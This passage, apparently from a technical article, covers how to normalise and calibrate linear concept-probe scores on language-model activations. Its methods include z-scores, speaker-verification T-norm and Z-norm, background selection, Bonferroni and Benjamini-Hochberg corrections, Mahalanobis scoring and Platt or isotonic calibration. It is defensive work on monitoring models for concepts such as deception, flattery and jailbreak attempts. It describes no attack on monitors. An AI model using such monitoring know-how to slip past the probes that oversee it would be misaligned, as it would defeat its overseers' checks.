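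The min-max values in the table use the median highest and lowest scores at each background size. These min-max values differ between probes and fall as the background grows, because a larger sample contains more extreme scores. An operator who collected 1,000 inputs for one concept and 100,000 for another would get different scales even if the two score distributions were identical.

Percentiles recover the shares in the first column, but they need a lot of data. Among 1,000 background inputs, only one or two would score above 3 on the normal probe, so the estimate of that share is noisy. Every score above the highest background score also gets the same p-value, 1/(n + 1), so the operator still needs the raw score to rank the most extreme inputs on a single concept.

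### One threshold for many speakers

Engineers met this problem decades ago in speaker verification, where a system checks whether a recording is of the claimed speaker. The system stores a model of each enrolled speaker's voice and scores the recording against the claimed speaker's model. Matějka, Novotný and colleagues (2017) explain in *Analysis of Score Normalization in Multilingual Speaker Recognition* that different speakers' models can produce different score distributions, so a single threshold won't work for all of them. The speaker's model corresponds to the concept probe, the recording to the monitored input, and recordings of other people (impostors) to the background inputs.

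Li and Porter (1988) described two corrections in *Normalizations and Selection of Speech Segments for Speaker Recognition Scoring*. One used the mean and variance of a recording's scores against many speakers' models. It resembles T-norm, which Matějka and colleagues credit to a 2000 paper by Auckenthaler, Carey and Lloyd-Thomas. The other used the range of scores between the claimed speaker's model and other speakers' models, and it made acceptance thresholds easier to set. This correction led to Z-norm, the equivalent of the per-concept z-score, which standardises a speaker's scores with the mean and standard deviation of impostors' scores on that speaker's model.

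T-norm scores the same recording against other speakers' models, then subtracts the mean of those scores from the original score and divides by their standard deviation. The equivalent for concepts is to compare one probe's score with those of many other probes on the same input, which removes whatever raises all of them together. The two earlier probes, with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), both respond to the model's confidence. An activation of (5, 2) scores 4.6 on one and 1.4 on the other. Subtracting their mean of 3 removes the contribution of confidence and leaves 1.6 and −1.6.

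Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, do something similar for image generators. They measure a descriptor's distance to several target concepts and subtract the average of those distances from each one. They do this because a descriptor that makes the generator produce black-and-white pictures, for instance, may be far from every target concept but still clearly closer to one than to another.

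In monitoring, T-norm understates each concept when an input contains many of them, because their high scores raise the mean. It also mixes scores from different probes, so those scores should already be on a common scale. Speaker researchers often combine the two methods by applying them in sequence or by averaging the two normalised scores, which they call S-norm.

Mirghafori and Heck (2002), in *An Adaptive Speaker Verification System*, tested whether Z-norm gives the error rate an operator asks for. They chose a target rate of false accepts and looked up the corresponding z-score, first assuming a normal distribution and then using real impostor scores from another collection of recordings. With the normal distribution, a 1% target gave 1.18% false accepts and a 5% target gave 5.50%. With the real scores, the rates were 0.94% and 5.21%. The normal distribution was wrong in their data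 too, but by far less than in the skewed example above. This comparison didn't include targets below 1%, where the tails matter most.

They also found that Z-norm improved the system's accuracy with as few as 30 impostor recordings, and that the gains levelled off at around 180. With only 30, it worked better to keep each speaker's own mean but use the average standard deviation for all speakers, probably because the individual standard deviations were too noisy. An operator with few background inputs could do the same for concepts if the concepts' scores have similar spreads, which they won't in a model with a few dominant directions.

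### Choosing the background

A normalised score depends on the background used to compute it, and an unsuitable background can give worse results than no normalisation. Matějka and colleagues compared backgrounds on telephone recordings in Tagalog and Cantonese, using a weighted measure of misses and false alarms at the best single threshold, where lower is better. The result was 0.954 without normalisation. Z-norm reduced it to 0.881 with a background of mostly other languages and channels, and to 0.793 with one that matched the test recordings. In *Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification with Domain-Balanced Hard Prototype Mining and Language-Dependent Score Normalization* (2020), a variant of S-norm with a background from the general collection VoxCeleb raised the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the miss and false-alarm rates are equal) from 2.14% to 2.46%. A Farsi background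 from the same domain as the test lowered it to 1.69%.

A mismatched background also makes the false-positive rate miss its target. Mirghafori and Heck set a 6% target and got 6.01% on English digits, where the background speakers read the same digits as the impostors. On Japanese digit strings, where the texts matched less well, the same target gave 9.08%. Recordings with the wrong text tend to get lower scores, which made the thresholds too low.

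If the traffic is varied, a monitor can use a different background for each input. Matějka and colleagues got their best result, a cost of 0.673, with a version of S-norm that used only the 200 highest-scoring background recordings from a large mixed pool each time. A concept monitor might likewise compare a coding question only with other coding questions. The score then measures how unusual the input is among similar inputs rather than in all traffic.

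Background inputs from the same source as the monitored data can still make results worse. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels who is speaking in recorded meetings, with one acceptance threshold for everyone. Without normalisation, the system correctly named 81.6% of the enrolled speakers' segments at a threshold that accepted 1% of segments from unenrolled speakers. Z-norm with an external background raised this to 85.3%, but using the other enrolled speakers as the background lowered it to 41.7%.

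This happened because many speakers had enrolled in the same meetings. Their recordings shared a room and a microphone, so they resembled each other, which gave those speakers high background means. Scores for segments from later meetings weren't raised in the same way, so the normalisation subtracted an offset they didn't contain. The system rejected most segments from the speakers with the highest means and produced many false alarms for speakers who had enrolled separately.

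The same could easily happen with concept probes if the training examples for all the other concepts serve as a ready-made background. If one person wrote the deception and flattery examples from a single template, the deception probe may score the flattery examples highly just because of the template. Its baseline would then be too high for real traffic, which doesn't follow the template.

### When the background mentions the concept

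Ordinary text also mentions most concepts, some far more than others, which may shift their baseline scores by different amounts. *LLM Concept Probe Dashboard*, a 2025 software project, calculates z-scores relative to a set of negative examples. Its documentation gives each concept's average z-score across 100 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The average was −0.26 for mathematics, 0.41 for code, 1.17 for daytime and 2.83 for jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training). A threshold of 3 would therefore be barely above the average for jailbreak attempts.

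The developers attribute the large offsets to how often the concepts occur in WildChat, which does contain jailbreak attempts. The offsets could also reflect other differences between the chats and the negatives. The developers subtract each concept's offset from all its later scores, but the evidence that this helps is limited to one neutral prompt, "Tell me about water", where it reduced false alarms from six to one.

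How much damage real cases in the background do depends on the method. Suppose a probe scores N(0,1) on inputs without the concept and N(4,1) on inputs with it, and the operator wants a 1% false-positive rate. With a clean background the threshold is 2.33, and the probe detects 95% of cases. If 5% of the background inputs contain the concept, the results change as follows:

| Method | Threshold | Detection rate |
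|---|---|---|
| z-score | 3.29 | 76% |
| Percentile | 4.84 | 20% |
| z-score with median and median deviation | 2.54 | 93% |

The real cases in the background lower a new case's z-score by raising the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.33. They affect percentiles much more, since they make up nearly all of the top 1% of the background, and a new case has to outscore most of them to get a very high percentile. The last row replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with 1.48 times the median distance from the median. For a normal distribution, these equal the mean and standard deviation, but a few extreme scores barely change them. This replacement still doesn't account for the distribution's shape, so it is best to find the real cases and remove them before computing percentiles.

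A keyword filter would be unsuitable for this because it would also remove harmless text that belongs in the background. A news story about jailbreaks is not a jailbreak attempt, but the probe may well score it highly. If live traffic contains such stories, the background should contain them in the same proportion. The harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that Tsatsos tested are another example. Removing such inputs would make the threshold too low, causing false alarms when they appear in live traffic.

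### Emotions, personas and learned features

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built probes for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each probe was a direction, computed as the average activation over stories about that emotion minus the average over all the emotions. They then ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the directions that accounted for half of the variance in its activations, and removed the components along those directions from every probe. This changes the probe itself and reduces how much its score varies on neutral text. In their experiments it removed some token-to-token noise, but their qualitative findings were the same without it.

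Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma-2-27B and measured the lengths of the 171 directions. Directions for pleasant emotions tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.41 between a direction's length and its emotion's position on the axis from unpleasant to pleasant. Raw projections would therefore tend to have a larger scale for pleasant emotions, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the text. When Hollowell highlighted emotional words in ordinary documents, he marked only tokens that scored above each emotion's own 90th percentile.

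That rule marks about a tenth of the tokens for every emotion, so differences in scale no longer matter. It also hides any difference in how common the emotions are, because it marks as many tokens for fear as for joy even if the documents contain far more joy. The marked tokens may also have nothing to do with the emotion. At least 52% of the directions had their highest score on a token that Hollowell classes as structurally non-conceptual. Even in documents that contained the word for the emotion, the highest score fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Some of this is expected, since a language model can store the meaning of a passage at a later token, but it makes a single token's percentile hard to interpret.

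*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) scores five personality traits from 0 to 100. For each trait, it runs the model with prompts that express the trait, oppose it or are neutral, and uses the resulting activations as reference points for the scale. The score is closer to a position between reference points than to a measure of how rare a value is among background inputs, and it requires positive examples.

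Subtracting a baseline made the clearest difference in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026), which matches texts by their sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation down into many separate features. Some features were highly active in every text, so the raw cosine between any two texts was above 0.999. The paper subtracted each feature's average over a reference corpus and recorded only whether the result was above zero, which matched 19 of 20 texts correctly. Because both steps were applied together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the subtraction. Recording only the sign also discards how far each feature was above its baseline, which is the number a monitor would compare.

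### A thousand probes on one input

Even perfectly normalised scores produce many false alarms when there are many probes. If an input contains none of 1,000 concepts and each probe has a 1% false-positive rate, the expected number of false alarms is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. Dependence between the probes doesn't change this number, because expectations add regardless, but it does affect how the false alarms cluster. If the probes were independent, practically every input would trigger at least one. If they were all copies of each other, 99% of inputs would trigger none and the other 1% would trigger all 1,000.

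The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of probes. With 1,000 probes, to keep the chance of any false alarm on an input to at most 5%, the operator flags a concept only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the correction works even if the probes' scores are correlated. But an empirical p-value computed from n background inputs can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), so each probe needs at least 19,999 background inputs before it can raise an alarm.

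Using z-scores to avoid this problem relies on the scores being normally distributed. A normal distribution exceeds 3.89 with probability 0.005%, but on the skewed probe from earlier, 0.75% of background inputs exceed it. A thousand probes like that one would raise an average of 7.5 false alarms per input instead of the intended 0.05. Correcting for many concepts pushes the threshold far into the tail, where the assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable.

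Bonferroni also misses many real cases. The procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the concepts it flags instead of the chance of any false alarm. If q is the acceptable share, the procedure sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/m, and flags the first k concepts. Suppose q is 5% and the four lowest of 1,000 p-values are 0.00002, 0.00007, 0.00012 and 0.0004. Their limits are 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.00015 and 0.0002. The first three pass, so if no later p-value meets its limit, the procedure flags three concepts, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

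The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent p-values and for a certain kind of positive dependence, which covers normally distributed scores if none of the correlations between them are negative. Scores from probes for opposites, such as hot and cold, may well be negatively correlated. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli version works under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 concepts.

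Applying the procedure to each input separately works poorly when concepts are rare. When an input contains none of the concepts, every alarm is false, and the procedure only ensures that at most 5% of such inputs trigger one. If one in 1,000 inputs contains a monitored concept, a million inputs could include almost 50,000 with false alarms and at most 1,000 with real ones. To limit the share of false alarms across the whole batch, the operator could instead pool all billion p-values from those million inputs and run the procedure once. But even if it flagged 1,000 cases, the p-value limit would be only 0.00000005, and p-values that small require about 20 million background inputs for each concept.

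## Mahalanobis scoring

A z-score changes the scale of a probe's output but not the probe's direction w, so the probe still ranks inputs in the same order. Mahalanobis scoring, a name used for two quite different scores, also uses the covariance of the data to choose the direction.

One is a distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936. If μ⁺ is the mean activation over a concept's positive examples, the distance of an activation x from the concept is

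√((x − μ⁺)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁺)),

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. For uncorrelated entries, this means dividing each entry's deviation from its mean by that entry's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. For correlated entries, it means doing the same after whitening. A small distance means that x resembles a typical example of the concept.

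The other score is a projection. With δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ for the difference of the class means and μ for the background mean, the whitened projection is

z = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The projection is an ordinary linear probe with direction Σ⁻¹δ, divided by a constant. A large value means the concept is probably present. The Mahalanobis distance grows as x moves away from the concept's mean in any direction, while the projection depends only on x's component along Σ⁻¹δ.

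If Σ is the background covariance, the projection has unit variance for every concept. The background variance of any linear score is wᵀΣw, and here w = Σ⁻¹δ / √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), so

variance = δᵀΣ⁻¹ΣΣ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = 1,

whatever δ is. One covariance matrix therefore serves all the probes, and a new concept needs only its own δ.

Mahalanobis scoring differs from z-scoring another probe in its direction, Σ⁻¹δ, since both give scores unit variance. When Σ is the within-class covariance, this is the Fisher direction. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) restates the textbook result that this direction has a separation d′ of √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) and that no other linear direction has a larger one.

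The within-class and background covariances agree if the background contains no positives and varies in the same way as each class. Using the covariance of a whole training set, half of it positive, would be a mistake, because the difference δ between the class means adds ¼δδᵀ to the matrix. The probe direction stays the same, but the standard deviation of the negatives' scores shrinks from 1 to 1/√(1 + d′²/4). It becomes 0.89 for a concept with d′ = 1 and 0.45 for one with d′ = 4, so the two concepts' scores are no longer on the same scale.

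### How whitening changes the ranking

Suppose activations have two entries, each with variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The concept raises the average of the first entry by 1 and doesn't change the average of the second, so δ = (1, 0). A difference-of-means probe uses only the first entry. Its separation is 1 and its AUROC is 0.76, and z-scoring its scores changes neither.

The second entry has the same average with and without the concept, but it is correlated with the first entry, so it carries information about the noise there. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first keeps the concept's shift at 1 and reduces the variance from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The standard deviation is now 0.6, so the separation rises to 1/0.6 = 1.67 and the AUROC to 0.88. The Fisher direction makes the same correction, because Σ⁻¹δ = (2.78, −2.22) is proportional to (1, −0.8).

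The correction also changes how inputs rank. The difference-of-means probe scores the activation (1.5, 1.5) at 1.5 and the activation (1, 0) at 1, but their whitened projections are 0.5 and 1.67. In the first activation, the high second entry suggests that the first entry is high because the two normally vary together. The second activation's first entry can't be explained this way, since its second entry is 0.

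The benefit of whitening depends on the shape of the data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the Fisher direction matches the difference of means when both classes have the same spherical covariance (equal variances and no correlations).

### From the projection to log-odds

Suppose the positives and negatives are both normally distributed and share the covariance Σ. The logarithm of each class's density at x is then minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to that class's mean, plus a constant that is the same for both. Subtracting one from the other cancels the constant and the terms that are quadratic in x. After adding the base rate π, the log-odds that the concept is present are

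ln(π/(1−π)) + δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁻) − ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

This rule underlies linear discriminant analysis, which *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (2011) presents as the optimal way to classify such data. If the background consists of negatives, the rule is equivalent to the earlier formula ln(π/(1−π)) + d′z − d′²/2, where z is the whitened projection.

In the correlated example, the activation (1, 0) has log-odds of 2.78 − 1.39 = 1.39 at even prior odds, which is a probability of 80%. The activation (1.5, 1.5) has log-odds of −0.56, or 36%. At a base rate of 10%, the two probabilities fall to 31% and 6%.

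Dividing by √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) makes scores comparable in rarity, if the background distributions have the same shape. But the divisor is also the separation between the two classes, which affects the log-odds, so equally rare scores can imply different probabilities. In *Don't Ask*, a probe for wellbeing in Gemma 3 27B separated happy texts from sad ones by 6.29 standard deviations, while a probe for focus separated focused texts from distracted ones by only 1.54. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose each probe's layer using the same 40 texts. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, a score three standard deviations above the mean of the lower-scoring class would imply a probability of 97% for focus and 29% for wellbeing, at even prior odds.

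Logistic regression can find the same direction as a whitened difference-of-means probe without computing a covariance matrix. Marks and Tegmark prove that it does so on average for normally distributed classes with a shared covariance. Whitening therefore adds little to a well-fitted logistic regression probe beyond what a z-score gives it, and matters most for difference-of-means probes. When the classes aren't normal, the two methods can differ, and *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes that logistic regression can then be more flexible.

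### Why the distance is a weak concept score

If the average negative in the correlated example is at (0, 0) and the average positive is at (1, 0), an activation at (3, 1) has a 99% probability of containing the concept, assuming even prior odds. Yet its Mahalanobis distance from the average positive is 2.24, while the average negative's is only 1.67. The activation is farther away because it has much more of the concept than the average positive does.

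High dimensions cause a worse problem. When activations have 4,096 entries, the squared distance of a positive from its own class mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91 if activations are normally distributed. For a concept with a separation of 2, the squared distance of a negative averages 4,096 + 2² = 4,100. The difference of 4 is small compared with the standard deviation, so the distance has an AUROC of 0.51, while the whitened projection has an AUROC of 0.92 on the same data.

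Most research on Mahalanobis scores in neural networks nevertheless concerns the distance, because it began with out-of-distribution detection. This task is to recognise inputs unlike anything in a network's training data, so a detector has no particular direction to measure along. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) modelled each class of an image classifier as a normal distribution with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes. It scored each input by its distance to the nearest class mean.

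In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, had to reject pictures of house numbers while accepting 95% of familiar images. Using the plain Mahalanobis distance, it rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 86.6% for ODIN, the leading earlier method. Slightly perturbing every input raised the Mahalanobis rate to 92.3%, combining scores from several layers alone raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%.

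Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked at unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, images from CIFAR-10 stood out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The remaining directions contributed much of the distance but looked the same for both collections. Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared distance to the mean of all the training data, using that data's overall covariance:

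relative distance = D²(class) − D²(all data).

Contributions that both terms share largely cancel. The AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81 on this task. With a pre-trained language model, it rose from 0.75 to 0.92 for spotting requests that a chatbot wasn't built to handle. After the model was fine-tuned on the chatbot's requests, both distances reached 0.98, so the correction matters less when training has already removed the irrelevant variation.

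For a concept probe, the natural Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the concept's mean minus the squared distance to the background mean. If both distances use the same covariance, the quadratic terms cancel and the score ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of the whitened projection. In the example with 4,096 entries, this raises the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.92.

Later work has adjusted the covariance and the distances. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) raised the average AUROC of the plain distance on similar-looking images from 0.69 to 0.80, and also improved the relative version. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variance of an input's distances to all the class means instead of only the distance to the nearest one.

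### What the length of a whitened activation measures

When the distance formula uses the mean of all the data, the distance is the length of the whitened vector. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) compared this length in six image encoders with an image's average cosine distance to its 20 nearest neighbours, a measure that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.70 to 0.93 and averaged 0.80, so the length is a fairly good measure of how unusual an image is.

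Most of that information comes from directions with little variance. In one version of CLIP, the 95 directions with the largest variance accounted for 66% of a vector's squared length before whitening. Afterwards, every direction counted equally, so they accounted for only 12%, roughly their share of the 768 dimensions. Ahnouch and Elaachak then scored the high-variance and low-variance directions separately on out-of-distribution detection. They tried two encoders, each with COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) or CIFAR-100 as the familiar images, and averaged the AUROC over five unfamiliar collections:

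| Score | CLIP, COCO | CLIP, CIFAR-100 | DINOv2, COCO | DINOv2, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole whitened length | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.974 | 0.907 |
| Low-variance directions only | 0.896 | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.916 |
| High-variance directions only | 0.414 | 0.801 | 0.167 | 0.212 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.688 | 0.895 | 0.957 | 0.939 |

The low-variance directions alone did as well as the whole vector. A large whitened length is therefore good evidence that an input is strange, but little evidence of which concept it contains.

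Thresholds on the length are also unreliable when they assume a normal distribution. Under that assumption, 1% of images should have exceeded the threshold, but 31% did. The low-variance entries of an image tend to be large or small together, so lengths vary about six times as much as a normal distribution predicts. Setting the threshold from the measured lengths brought the rate down to 1.0%. Even then, a nominal 1% threshold flagged 3.65% of images pointing away from the direction of largest variance and none of those pointing along it.

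A normal approximation is safer for the whitened projection than for the distance. The individual whitened entries in this study were close to normal, and Ying and colleagues found that most probe scores in three language models were also close to normal within each class. Even so, a small departure from normality can still matter far out in the tail.

### Estimating the covariance

So far we have assumed that we know Σ. A covariance matrix for 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. If we estimate it from fewer examples than entries, the examples don't vary at all in some directions, so the estimated variance there is zero and the matrix has no inverse.

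The covariance estimate also needs many more independent examples than entries. Let r be the number of entries divided by the number of independent examples. For normally distributed data and large numbers of both, using an estimated covariance multiplies the Fisher direction's separation by √(1 − r), even if δ is exact. The score's standard deviation on new background inputs is 1/(1 − r) instead of the intended 1. With 8,192 examples, r is 0.5, so the separation is 71% of what the true covariance would give, and the standard deviation is 2. A nominal z-score of 3 is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the background mean. With 40,960 examples, the separation is 95% and the standard deviation is 1.11.

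This inflation is about the same for all concepts if they share one estimate of Σ, but the scales diverge if each concept has its own estimate from a different number of examples. Z-scoring the finished probes on fresh background inputs corrects the scale but can't recover the lost separation. Estimating Σ from background inputs can reduce both problems, and these inputs are easy to collect because they don't need labels for the concept.

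Errors in δ are harder to avoid. Suppose Σ is exactly right, the true separation is 2 and each class has 25 examples. After whitening, the sampling error in each entry of δ has variance 2/25 = 0.08. Over 4,096 entries, these errors add about 328 to the squared length of δ, whose true value is 4. The resulting probe has a separation of about 4/√332 = 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.56. With 1,000 examples per class, the AUROC is 0.79, still below the ideal 0.92. *Optimal estimation of functionals of high-dimensional mean and covariance matrix* (2019) cites a proof by Bickel and Levina that standard linear discriminant analysis can do no better than random guessing in high dimensions.

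Whitening makes such errors matter more because it gives weight to directions that barely vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that activations with 8,192 entries had an effective dimensionality below 100. Scaling the thousands of other directions to unit variance gives them equal weight, whether or not they carry information about the concept.

### Shrinkage and diagonal scaling

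The usual remedy is shrinkage, which replaces Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Adding the same amount λ to the variance in every direction hardly affects the large variances and keeps the small ones away from zero. As λ grows, the direction moves from the Fisher direction towards the difference of means. In the correlated example, where the exact covariance is known, λ = 1 gives a result in between:

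| Method | Direction | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Diagonal scaling | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Shrinkage, λ = 1 | (1, −0.4) | 1.39 | 0.84 |
| Fisher direction | (1, −0.8) | 1.67 | 0.88 |

Here shrinkage only does harm, because there is no estimation error to reduce, but it can help with real activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried 13 values of λ on probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, with fewer examples than dimensions. The best probes had λ close to the average within-class variance per entry. Their AUROC on held-out examples was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

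The right λ depends on the model's units. The average variance was about 0.01 in the Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in the Gemma model, so a λ that worked in one would be far too large or too small for the other. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, letting λ go to zero leaves only the part of δ in directions where the training examples of each class don't vary, rather than giving the Fisher direction.

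A direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for steering. In the correlated example, steering along the Fisher direction lowers the second entry, although the concept has no effect on it. Sadeghi and Becker found similarly that, for truthfulness, the Fisher direction with λ equal to the average variance changed the models' preference for true answers by only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, when both had the same effect on neutral text.

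Other forms of shrinkage involve different trade-offs. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) shrinks the covariance of a language model's activations towards its diagonal, which weakens the correlations but preserves each entry's variance. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) classifies texts with very few examples per class, so it subtracts each class's mean and pools what remains into one covariance matrix. It doesn't use a separate matrix for each class because that method fails with two examples per class.

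Diagonal scaling ignores the correlations and divides each entry of δ by that entry's variance. This requires estimating 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million numbers. It doesn't help in the correlated example, where both variances are already 1, but it handles a few very large entries well.

In *Don't Ask*, diagonal scaling kept the probes in the Gemma 3 models from losing or reversing their separation, and the interest probe in Qwen 2.5 7B also needed it. With the scaling, all 32 probes, for four concepts in eight models, separated the held-out texts in the intended direction. Z-scoring the output of a reversed wellbeing probe would not have helped, because sad texts would still have scored higher than happy ones.

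### When covariances differ

The log-odds formula assumes that positives and negatives have the same covariance. Suppose that after whitening, a concept's negatives score N(0,1) but its positives have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A score of −4 is then about 17 times as likely to come from a positive as from a negative, because the positives are more spread out. The linear formula gives a likelihood ratio of e⁻¹⁰, so the input would be classed as a negative.

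The background distribution is unaffected, so the score is still exactly as rare as its z-score implies. But two concepts with equal scores can now have different probabilities, even if they have the same base rate and the same difference between their means.

Giving every concept its own covariance would allow for such differences, but would require estimating many more numbers. The relative distance would then also need a correction for the overall size of each covariance, which is a constant for each concept. Omitting it shifts the scores of different concepts by different amounts, but the mistake doesn't show up in AUROC because the ranking for each concept stays the same.

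Separate covariances can make detection worse. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) detects unsafe inputs by how poorly a reconstruction fits a language model's activations. It divides activations into clusters and compares a simple whitened length with a Mahalanobis distance that uses a separate covariance for each cluster. The Mahalanobis distance gave a lower AUROC than the whitened length on all six models, even with the best of four values of λ. The difference was at most 0.035 on four models, but on the other two the AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.577 and from 0.904 to 0.785.

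### Evidence on comparability

None of these studies tests whether equal Mahalanobis scores mean the same thing for different concepts. Sadeghi and Becker report separate AUROCs for truthfulness and sentiment, and *Don't Ask* reports the separation for each probe individually. Neither measures how many background inputs exceed a shared threshold on each probe, or how often the concept is present at a given score.

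The closest evidence comes from image classifiers. Lee and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean and got about the same accuracy as the network's own output layer, so distances to different classes were comparable enough to pick the right class for a single image. Classification is easier than monitoring because each image belongs to exactly one class and its distances are never compared with another image's. Anything unusual about the image raises its distance to every class, and the shared increase cancels when those distances are compared.

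Comparisons between images are less reliable. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined a SwinV2 network whose classes differ greatly in average activation length. Images with longer activations got larger distances, whether or not they were familiar. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the network also accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 31.3% for a less accurate network whose activation lengths varied less. SwinV2's class variances also deviated much more from the shared covariance, with a deviation score of 0.26 against 0.05.

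Rescaling every activation to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance reduced SwinV2's deviation score to 0.12 and consistently improved detection across 44 models. Ahnouch and Elaachak, however, found that it raised DINOv2's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.954 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar images but lowered CLIP's from 0.895 to 0.853 with COCO. They attribute the gain to removing a difference in activation length between unfamiliar and familiar images, which had distorted the covariance estimate.

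## Converting each concept's scores into probabilities

The scores so far measure how unusual an input is for a concept. To learn how likely the concept is to be present, an operator needs to calibrate the probe by fitting a function that turns scores into probabilities, using labelled examples with and without the concept. The right function depends on how well the scores separate these two groups and on the concept's base rate, so each concept needs its own.

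The labelled examples must not come from the probe's training data, because a probe that separates that data perfectly looks far more reliable than it is.

### Three ways to fit the conversion

Platt scaling puts the raw score s through a logistic curve:

p = σ(as + c).

The slope a sets how quickly the probability p rises with the score, and the offset c moves the curve left or right. Fitting a and c means minimising the average log loss over the labelled examples, and it doesn't change the probe. The loss is −ln p for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one.

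This method assumes that the log-odds rise linearly with the score, which is true if the positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width. For z-scores, the slope is then d′ and the offset is ln(π/(1−π)) − d′²/2. For the earlier deception, threat and flattery probes, the correct slopes are 2, 2 and 1 and the correct offsets are −4.20, −8.91 and −2.70, so a single curve would be wrong for at least two of the three concepts.

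Fitting two numbers doesn't take many labels, but the result is least certain at high scores, where accuracy matters most for monitoring. Suppose the classes are two standard deviations apart, as for deception, and the operator has 50 positives and 50 negatives. The standard error of the log-odds at a score of 3 is then about 0.83. If the base rate is 10%, the true probability at that score is 86%, and the estimate would typically fall between 73% and 93%. With 1,000 labels, the range narrows to 82–89%.

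Temperature scaling has only one parameter, T:

p = σ(s/T).

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, and a T below 1 pushes it away. With T = 2, a score of 4 drops from 98% to 88%. A score of zero stays at 50% whatever T is, so the method assumes that the probe has the right midpoint and is only too confident or not confident enough. It doesn't suit difference-of-means probes, which have no meaningful zero, and it can't correct for a base rate. It also wouldn't have fixed the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues, whose probabilities were mostly too low, because changing T raises probabilities on one side of 50% and lowers them on the other. Platt scaling could raise both by adding an offset, but the size of the error varied across datasets, so no single offset would have been right for all of them.

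Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the labelled examples by score and starts with each label (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative) as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two and replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until nothing is out of order. For eight examples with these labels, from the lowest score to the highest, the result is:

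| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The curve can take any rising shape, but it needs many labels. Here the highest step has a probability of 1 based on a single example. Even a step with 20 examples, half of them positive, has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A common rule of thumb is to prefer Platt scaling with fewer than about 1,000 labels. If the concept is rare, a random sample of that size may still be useless, since 1,000 random inputs would contain about one threat. The operator then has to collect extra positives and correct for the base rate.

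None of these methods can assign a lower-scoring input a higher probability than a higher-scoring one, unless a fitted Platt curve has a negative slope. This is a problem if high and low scores both indicate the concept, which can happen when positives are more spread out than negatives.

### What ECE and the Brier score measure

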